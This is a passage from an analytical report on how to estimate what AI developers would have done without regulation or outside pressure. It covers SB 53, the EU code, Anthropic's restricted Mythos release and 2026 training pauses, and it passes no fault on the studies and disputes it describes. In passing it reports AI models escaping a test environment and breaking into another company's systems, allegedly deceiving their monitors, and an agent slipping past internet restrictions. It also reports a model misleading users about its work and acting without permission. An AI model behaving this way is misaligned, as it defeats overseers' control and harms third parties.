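They compare the problem to someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. By that standard, none of the mines made a difference, although together they caused the disease. Courts in some places hold every owner liable anyway. AI companies could end up in the same position, where each can correctly show that its own safeguards are pointless because the others have dropped theirs.

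A law that constrains one developer can also preserve safeguards at others. Suppose six developers have competitor clauses, which let them lower their safeguards in response to competitors, and a law stops only the most careless of the six from lowering its safeguards. The other five then never have a reason to use their clauses. An evaluator who checked each developer separately would find that the law required nothing new of those five, and would overlook its role in preserving their safeguards.

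Neither rule clearly forbids the clauses. A developer that lowers its safeguards under a clause already in its framework is arguably complying with that framework, so SB 53 might not require a justification. The EU code exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable model is free to download. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether developers can make the same comparison for safety measures.

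### Comparing the signatories with Meta

The EU code seems to offer a comparison group, because some companies refused to sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, but it doesn't list Meta.

Twenty-two companies is already a small sample, and most of them can't be used here because the safety chapter applies only to the few that make the most advanced models. Six of the seven developers in the first table signed that chapter. This leaves Meta as the only comparison, so anything else that happens at Meta, such as a change of management, would look like an effect of not signing.

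Self-selection would normally make the signatories look better. Yet by METR's count, Meta's framework had all nine elements though Meta did not sign the code, and xAI, which signed part of it, had six. The decision to sign probably depended on things other than the quality of a company's framework, such as the copyright chapter, which xAI also declined, so comparing only these two companies is a poor way to judge whether signing makes a framework worse.

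The main problem with comparing signatories to refusers is that the AI Act binds both, so the comparison can measure only the effect of signing the code. A larger group of refusers wouldn't solve this. Suppose the act raised every developer's safety score from 50 to 70, and signing the code added nothing. The signatories and Meta would all score 70, and the comparison would show no effect, even though the act had added 20 points.

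### Compliance in 2026

The timing of new frameworks is the best sign that the rules had some effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, also thinks the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions.

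Companies had updated their frameworks before without a deadline, so some of these updates would probably have happened anyway. The rules may have done more to add detail than to prompt the updates.

The most serious enforcement so far seems to rest on older law. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law but doesn't mention SB 53.

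OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines.

The baseline for SB 53 is therefore a California that already had some relevant law. In the lawsuit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, which SB 53 also forbids when the claims concern catastrophic risk. If he wins, SB 53's ban will seem to have added less than it did before, because developers could already be held liable for false claims.

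SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Developers must report an incident only if it causes injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Bonta accuses OpenAI's models of trying to deceive their monitors, so the deception condition might apply. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks applies even if nobody is hurt.

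The attack also makes it harder to compare safety spending before and after the rules. OpenAI promised afterwards to invest "significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the attack came in July and EU enforcement began in August. If OpenAI's safety budget doubled between 2025 and 2027, the accounts wouldn't show how much of the increase each event caused.

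### Calculating the baseline

When there is no comparison group, an economist can use a model to estimate what companies would have done without a rule. She specifies what each company gains from safety and what it pays for it, then calculates what it would choose with and without the rule. The difference is the rule's estimated effect. The estimate depends on whether she has the companies' motives right.

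Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, say for hospitals. Safer products bring in more money, which the two companies share. In the simplest version:

developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

β₀ is the level of safety when the developer finishes, and β₁ is the level in the final product. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, of which the developer's share is δ. The costs, c₀ and c₁, multiply the square of the safety each company adds, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

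Suppose r is $4m, the companies share it equally, and both costs are $1m. Each company then receives $2m for every unit of final safety. Each adds one unit, because adding more would cost it over $2m a unit. Final safety is 2, and each company makes a profit of $3m.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 1.8. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8, because the developer can stop investing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist spends $3.24m to reach 1.8 and still makes a profit of $0.36m, so it stays in business. The developer makes $3.6m without investing anything, which is more than it made before the rule.

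| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| None | 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A strict minimum for the specialist raises safety, because the developer has to contribute enough to keep the specialist in business. The last row illustrates Laufer and colleagues' other main result. Each company receives only half the revenue from its own safety work, so both do too little without regulation. Setting minimums for both companies doubles the level of safety and raises each company's profit to $4m.

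In the third row, regulation backfires because it applies only to the specialist. SB 53 and the EU code regulate the developers of general-purpose models. They look more like the fifth row, where the minimum equals what the developer already does, so it has no effect. But the model covers only one round of decisions, so it leaves out companies that act before a law arrives or that would later have cut back on safety without one.

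*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a minimum safety standard does not backfire. The paper assumes that several competing firms pay one provider for access to its AI model, and that more safety training means fewer accidents. Under these assumptions, a minimum standard raises safety investment whether it applies to the provider or to the firms, though a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and to their not modeling competition or bargaining directly.

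The order of bargaining and investment seems particularly important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before either invests, so the developer keeps its half even if it invests nothing. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If it skimped on safety, its AI model would be less valuable and customers would pay less for it.

In the invented example, a minimum no longer backfires if the companies act in Tsoy's order. The developer invests first, the two companies then agree on a fixed fee that gives each half of the remaining gain, and the specialist invests last. The specialist now keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so it adds 2 units. The developer still adds 1, and final safety is 3. A minimum of 1.8 for the specialist changes nothing, and a minimum of 3.4 leads the developer to add 1.13 units instead of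 1. The costs and customers are the same as before, so a regulator worried about backfiring should find out when real companies agree on prices. AI developers generally set prices after building a model, which is closer to Tsoy's order.

Tsoy's result still can't show that SB 53 works, because Tsoy deliberately left catastrophic risks out of the model, and those are the only risks SB 53's framework has to cover. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. The agency will pay for a safer chatbot because mistakes lose it customers, but it has little reason to pay extra to prevent a pandemic.

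If customers won't pay to prevent catastrophes, both models imply that companies would do almost nothing to prevent them without a law. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published frameworks for such risks before a law required them to. They may have done so out of conviction, to keep worried employees or to avoid stricter regulation. A model would have to include motives like these before its baseline could be used to judge SB 53. If the main motive was fear of regulation, part of that baseline is an effect of outside pressure.

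## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and let only selected organisations use it, though no law required this. Anthropic's reason was safety. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that criminals could do great damage with it. But Mythos was also expensive to run, and Anthropic was already having trouble meeting demand with the servers it had, so it might have limited the model even without the safety concern.

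The baseline here removes Anthropic's concern about hacking, rather than a law, and keeps its commercial interests. If those interests alone would have led Anthropic to limit the release in the same way, the release is poor evidence of what the company would do when caution costs it money.

### From eleven partners to the public

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100m of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer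 equally capable models once it could block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the project.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It does the same with attempts at distillation, or training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions never used the older model.

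Anthropic still divides its releases this way. In September it released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Four explanations

Anthropic says it restricted the release for safety reasons. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Nolan that it released Fable 5 in June because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Some outsiders also found the original limit reasonable. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, independent developer Willison calls the security risks credible and thinks giving trusted teams a head start is worthwhile.

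Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told its investors the delay was due to a shortage of computing power. OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so it had an interest in investors believing this.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, suspected a mix of motives. *Anthropic's New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026), a summary of his article from the day after the announcement, lists real security concerns, a shortage of computing power, a focus on business customers, and a wish to stop Chinese developers from distilling the model.

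Sceptics think the limit was marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, written in June, Thompson sympathises with them but accepts that the cautious release was justified. He thinks Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments and that they are also very good for business.

If he is right, there may be no single real motive. It is more useful to ask what Anthropic would have done if one motive had been missing. If the danger and the shortage of chips were each enough reason to limit Mythos, Anthropic would still have limited it without one of them.

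### Telling the explanations apart

Process tracing, which Carter and colleagues recommend for development bank loans, sorts evidence by how well it separates one explanation from its rivals.

The safety explanation, that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because it could hack, requires Mythos to be able to hack. Confirming that it can would support this explanation only a little, because a dangerous model can also be expensive to run, and Anthropic could have limited the release for that reason instead. Finding that Mythos was harmless would almost rule out the safety explanation.

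Other evidence would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were true, such as a memo cancelling a planned public release on the day the hacking tests came back. Finding such a memo would nearly settle the matter, but failing to find one would mean little, because companies don't write everything down.

Evidence that is equally likely under every explanation is no help at all. Here is how far each kind would move somebody who began at 50%, with invented figures:

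| Kind of evidence | Chance of finding it if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after finding it | Probability after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has to exist | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Only this explanation would produce it | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Fits every explanation | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

For Mythos, reasonable predictions would be:

| Explanation | Price | Partners | New computing contracts | Safeguards at public release |
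|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Nothing in particular | Organisations that protect widely used software | Release doesn't depend on them | Blocks on hacking and biology |
| Shortage of capacity | High, then falling as capacity grows | Anyone who will pay, up to a limit on total use | Release follows them | Limits on how much people use, not on what they ask |
| Protection against copying | Nothing in particular | Companies unlikely to copy the model | Release doesn't depend on them | Blocks on distillation and on building rival models |
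| Marketing | High enough to suggest something special | Famous names and large customers | Release doesn't depend on them | As light as possible, to avoid annoying customers |

### What outsiders could check

There is good evidence that Mythos could hack. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which the maintainers have since fixed. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let others confirm later that it had the details in April. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, independently confirmed that Mythos could complete a simulated takeover of a whole network, according to Digital Applied (2026), but added that real systems often have extra protections. This evidence supports the safety explanation, which requires the danger to have been real, but it doesn't show that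 the danger was the reason for the limit.

The choice of partners fits several explanations for the restricted release. Apple and Microsoft make software that billions of people depend on, but they are also famous and rich, so including them could have served publicity or revenue as well as safety. The Linux Foundation and open-source maintainers are better evidence of a safety motive, because they are unlikely to bring in much revenue. Google's inclusion is slight evidence against the explanation that Anthropic feared copying, since Google builds rival models, but Thompson was writing about Chinese developers.

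The price is consistent with a shortage of capacity. Quartz (2026) reported that it fell by 60% between April and June, to $10 and $50 per million tokens. But Anthropic may have cut it simply to attract the public, and outsiders can't see what the model costs to run. The $100m of free use seems inconsistent with a shortage of chips, but it was small next to Anthropic's sales, which The Information put at an annual rate of $19bn early in the year.

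The timing of at least one computing contract also fits. traeai, a site that summarises talks, mentions a deal for computing power from SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in its notes on an Anthropic event of 6 May. The event took place about a month before Fable 5 came out. But Anthropic needed more chips for its other models, so it would probably have made the deal regardless of its plans for Mythos. The date of a contract also doesn't show when Anthropic began using the chips to serve customers.

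Anthropic was still short of capacity when it released Fable 5. According to Quartz, subscribers could use the model at no extra charge only until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits until supply caught up with demand. If a shortage had been the only problem in April, Anthropic could have charged for use then too, at a higher price, instead of choosing who could buy.

The best evidence against a pure capacity explanation is the difference in who could buy Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone could buy Fable 5, with its blocks on hacking and biology, but only vetted partners could buy Mythos 5. A shortage of chips can't explain this difference, because the two are the same model at the same price and so presumably cost about the same to run.

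Marketing doesn't explain the safeguards well either, because they annoyed customers. Anthropic acknowledged complaints that the safeguards blocked too much. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help catch misuse, and Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 as a result, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*. Thompson suspects Anthropic will eventually want to train models on this data, which would make the policy profitable, but Anthropic says it won't train on it.

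Some of the safeguards did protect Anthropic from rivals. Besides blocking distillation, Fable 5 at first deliberately gave worse help to anyone building an advanced AI model, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it didn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but its terms of service also forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. After researchers protested, Anthropic said it would pass these requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user (Fortune, 2026). Either a desire to prevent copying or Anthropic's stated view of safety would explain this limit. The blocks on biology are harder to explain as protection against copying.

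OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its best hacking models for vetted users, according to Axios. Under a common-practice test, the vetting would look like something AI companies do without a law requiring it. But the test wouldn't show whether they do it to protect the public or to avoid lawsuits.

### Anthropic's word on capacity

Only Anthropic knows how many chips it had to spare in April, and its public statements don't establish whether it had enough for a general release. Around the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government opposed giving more companies access to Mythos, partly because there wasn't enough computing power. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, says Anthropic wanted to add 70 companies to the existing group of about 50, and that officials feared slower service for the government itself. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not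 a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). That could be true for about 120 companies even if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the general public.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closest to denying a shortage in a June interview with Bloomberg, transcribed in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Asked about strained servers, he said he didn't think Anthropic had "bought too little compute by any reasonable standard", though he was talking about the whole business rather than Mythos. He also said that the company had planned for computing power to grow tenfold in a year, and that revenue had then more than tripled in three months, roughly an eightyfold annual rate. So he was defending the plan, not claiming that Anthropic had enough chips.

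Anthropic's most revealing statement about Mythos comes from a draft blog post exposed by a data leak in March. According to The Information, Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model was very expensive to serve and that the company would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic wrote this before it announced the limit and before anyone had accused it of hiding a shortage. It would have had little reason to do so if safety had been its only concern. The draft suggests that the public would have had to wait even if Mythos had been harmless, though it doesn't show that cost was the only obstacle.

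Anthropic's limit had two effects that need separate explanations. It kept the model's hacking abilities from unvetted users, and it made them wait nine weeks to use the model for ordinary work. A capacity shortage could explain the entire wait, but it can't explain the vetting, which has continued after the April shortage ended.

Capacity also determines how much the wait cost Anthropic. Amodei told Bloomberg that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, according to the summary published with the transcript. If Mythos would have raised sales by 10% from $19bn a year, waiting nine weeks would have cost about $330m in revenue. But if paying customers were already using all its chips, Anthropic could have sold Mythos only by selling less of something else, and the loss might have been close to zero.

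Even the vetting doesn't prove that Anthropic put safety ahead of profit. A company that cared only about money would still not want criminals to use its model to shut down a hospital. It would also worry about how the government might respond.

### Switched off in one evening

The US government responded three days after Fable 5 came out. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the directive, the company received the export control order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the directive to the Commerce Department.

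Anthropic decided to disable both models for all customers, though the order didn't tell it to cut off Americans. It said it had to do this to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also distinguishes the order from the company's response, and advises other developers to consider whether they need controls of this kind.

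Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and said the method had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Thompson reports that White House officials accused Anthropic's leaders of not taking legitimate concerns seriously. Anthropic first got approval to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

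The counterfactual is much clearer here than for the April limit. Anthropic had just launched the model and publicly objected to the government's order, yet it switched the model off within hours. It is hard to see a commercial reason for this, so Anthropic almost certainly would not have suspended access without the order, including for Americans.

The government may also have influenced the earlier limit. Anthropic said in April that it was already discussing Mythos with officials, and its finance chief later described working closely with the administration on the release, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. If Anthropic limited Mythos partly to avoid an order like the one in June, some of its caution was a response to outside pressure, even though no law applied.

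### Which condition came last?

Before a public release, Anthropic needed at least adequate safeguards and a model cheap enough to serve, so the release had to wait for whichever came last. Suppose the safeguards were ready on 1 May and the model became cheap enough on 9 June. Even without any concern about safety, the public would have waited until 9 June. If the dates were reversed, concern about safety would have delayed the release by 39 days.

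An outside evaluator could use Anthropic's records to find out whether safety concerns or a shortage of chips kept Mythos from the public. Test results would show when the safeguards became good enough. Weekly figures for how many chips were spare, and how many Mythos needed to answer a given number of requests, would show when Anthropic could have served the public and at what price.

The evaluator would also need the release plans, with their dates. If a plan from before the hacking tests already limited Mythos to a few dozen organisations, the tests weren't the reason for the limit. If Anthropic had planned a public release for April and cancelled it when the results came in, with no change in its supply of chips, that would be strong evidence that it restricted the release for safety.

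These records, like a borrower's letters of refusal, are weaker evidence if Anthropic wrote them knowing an evaluator would read them. For later models, an evaluator could reduce this problem by seeing the release plan before the safety tests begin and getting the capacity figures directly from the chip suppliers.

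## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

It is fairly easy to say what Anthropic would have done without the US government's order in June. Later in the year, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its models and Anthropic postponed training its next one, though nobody had ordered either company to. But by then both faced investigators and worried employees, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Any one of these pressures might have been enough to cause a pause, so it is harder to say what the companies would have done without them.

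### Three decisions to wait

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company did after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well, on its latest models meant for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company cited the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

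The second pause followed a much smaller incident. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that should have had no access to the live internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and searched for others. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote in a report quoted in Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026).

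OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and carried on with tasks without asking permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. OpenAI says this decision was separate from the pause.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

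The table lists these decisions alongside the pressures that were public by then. Most of the incidents come from a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Episode | What stopped | Dates | Pressures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Announced 18 August; large run restarted 28 August | Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI (June); Hugging Face break-in (disclosed 21 July); employees' letter (late July); Astra's hacking ability (7 August) |
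| OpenAI's second pause | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Incident 20 September; pause in the news by 27 September, shelving on 28 September | All of the above; Amodei's call for the industry to slow down (12 September); Senate hearing on rogue agents (same week as the shelving) |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model | In its share filing 26 October; announced 30 November | Break-ins by Anthropic's own models (disclosed 30 July); employees' letter; OpenAI's pauses; Federal Trade Commission inquiry (confirmed 30 September); stock market listing (19 November) |

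The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the leading AI companies could have influenced all three decisions. An agency official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A company may know about an investigation for months before the public does.

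The employees' letter may have mattered less than its size suggests. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counts 1,224 signatories from the leading AI companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. But it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). A company could therefore endorse the letter without pausing its own training.

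### Reasons given and reasons suspected

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the finding about Astra to the night before 7 August, more than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the finding can't have caused that first halt. The finding may have prolonged the pause in reinforcement learning or the hold on the largest run.

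OpenAI's response in September is harder to explain. It was about as broad as the response to hundreds of agents breaking into another company, even though one agent asking a chatbot for the capital of France was far less serious. Perhaps a second failure so soon after the first had destroyed OpenAI's confidence in the new safeguards. Or perhaps it didn't want to face a Senate hearing on rogue agents while it was still training agents. Senators usually announce hearings at least a week ahead, so OpenAI probably knew the hearing was coming.

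OpenAI might have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even without outside pressure, because an agent that misreports its own work is a poor product. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. But it was better at writing and at finishing complex tasks, so OpenAI gave up something customers would have paid for.

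Fear of lawsuits could also explain OpenAI's pauses. In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei accepts that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. A company that keeps training when it knows its safeguards have failed is easier to sue, so its lawyers would recommend a pause even if its engineers thought the danger had passed.

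Liability explains Anthropic's delay less well if no incident prompted it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the share filing disclosed both the delay and that four Anthropic models had reached outside computer systems during tests. But Anthropic said it had postponed pretraining to address a different problem, the risk that its weights would be stolen.

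Sceptics suspect that Anthropic was thinking about its share price. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, points out that the essay came eleven days after Anthropic's listing, and that the company's other 2026 warnings also came close to product launches or financing events. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had noted similar timing in June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown days after reportedly filing confidentially for its listing.

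Such coincidences are common at a busy company. If Anthropic had a launch or a financing event every three weeks, a statement made on a random day would fall within a week of one about 70% of the time. Anthropic also disclosed the delay in its filing of 26 October, among some 94 pages of risk factors, where it warned that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its rivals. A company would be unlikely to promote the delay there. If Anthropic had wanted the delay to raise its share price, it would have done better to publish the essay before selling the shares, although securities rules restrict publicity around a share sale and may explain the essay's timing. The listing is probably a better explanation for the publicity than for the delay itself.

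A stock market listing could even discourage a pause. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, expected that OpenAI's August announcement would have moved its share price sharply had the company been public. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of its own announcement, but MSCI was adding Anthropic to its share indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

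Tech Trenches also suggests that Anthropic may want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A company that has just raised $81bn can absorb such a delay more easily than a newcomer. But Tech Trenches also describes a draft bill that Anthropic promoted privately in October, under which the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1bn of damage. The draft makes Amodei's public position look less sincere, but it also weakens the idea that Anthropic wanted heavy regulation to keep rivals out.

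### When either pressure would have been enough

Suppose a company postpones a training run by six weeks after its models break into another company and a regulator opens an unrelated inquiry. Suppose also that either event alone would have caused the whole delay. Under the usual but-for test, the inquiry mattered only if the delay would not have happened without it. The break-in would have caused the delay anyway, so the inquiry fails the test, and the break-in fails it for the same reason. As with the asbestos mines, neither seems to have made a difference.

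Philosophers call this overdetermination. An evaluator can remove both pressures together, which correctly gives six weeks but doesn't show how much is due to each. To divide the six weeks, economists often use the Shapley value, which averages what each pressure adds when they are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. If the break-in comes first, it adds six weeks and the inquiry adds nothing, and the reverse is true if the inquiry comes first. Each therefore averages three weeks.

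The table compares this case with two others, in weeks of delay:

| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Break-in is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay with the break-in only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Delay with the inquiry only | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Delay with both | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of removing the break-in | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Effect of removing the inquiry | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 6 | 6 | 6 |
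| Shapley value of the break-in | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Shapley value of the inquiry | 3 | 3 | 2 |

When both pressures are needed, the but-for test attributes all six weeks to each, for a total of twelve. Shapley values always add up to the real total, but they are the same in the first two columns, even though dropping the inquiry would change nothing in one and cancel the whole delay in the other. A regulator deciding whether to continue an inquiry needs the but-for figure. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit, for example between two campaign groups that would otherwise each claim the full six weeks to their donors.

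The result of equal division also depends on how the evaluator lists the pressures. If the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission each hold an inquiry, and the break-in and the two inquiries would each be enough alone, the Shapley value assigns two weeks to each pressure, which makes four weeks for the government. If the evaluator counts the inquiries as one pressure, the government's share falls to three weeks.

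These calculations treat the two pressures as independent, but in 2026 they often weren't. The Hugging Face break-in helped bring about the Senate hearing, so removing the break-in probably also removes much of the reason for the hearing. In the first column, if the break-in had caused the inquiry, removing the break-in would cancel all six weeks, while removing only the inquiry would still change nothing.

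Nobody knows which column describes OpenAI in September, so the estimate is again a range. If an evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that the inquiries and lawsuits alone would have produced a six-week pause, removing the incident would shorten the expected pause by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 weeks. At 40%, the reduction is 3.6 weeks. The process tracing used for the Mythos release could help narrow the range, but only if OpenAI let someone read its internal discussions from that week.

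### Late compared with what?

A delay has no length without a date on which the work would otherwise have begun:

additional delay = actual start − start without the pressure

The delay caused by safety work runs from the date training would have started without it, which may be later than the company planned. Suppose a company planned to start a run on 15 November and started it on 10 January, eight weeks later. If the chips weren't going to arrive until 27 December, the safety work caused only two weeks of the delay. If the company's runs usually start three weeks behind schedule, the right baseline is 6 December, and the safety work caused a delay of five weeks.

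In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that OpenAI no longer planned to list its shares in 2026 because worries about safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". But according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, OpenAI had already signalled that it was unlikely to be ready until 2027, so there was little or no delay relative to that earlier schedule.

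Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. "November to January" alone could mean a delay of anywhere from just under five weeks to thirteen. But Anthropic reported a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing, and even Tech Trenches believes that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. So there is good evidence that Anthropic postponed the run before it published the essay, but no good evidence of when the run would otherwise have begun.

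The start date of a delay can be as uncertain as its end date. Anthropic's limit on Mythos lasted nine weeks, counted from the announcement on 7 April. In an October post that Tech Trenches describes, Amodei counted from February to June, about four months. OpenAI's August pause has a stated length of two weeks but no published start or end date. On 1 September, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying Astra's release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks".

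Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company could make a delay verifiable by giving its training schedule to an outside evaluator before any safety concern arises. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let such evaluators work inside their companies, though thezvi says the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice. A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the schedule, as Anthropic did for the software flaws that Mythos found, and reveal the schedule later.

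Neither method would stop a company from filing an unrealistic schedule. If regulators gave credit for delays, a company that expected to start in January would have a reason to put down November, so that starting on time would look like a delay. An evaluator could compare the schedule with the company's orders for chips and electricity, which are expensive to fake, and with how late its earlier runs started.

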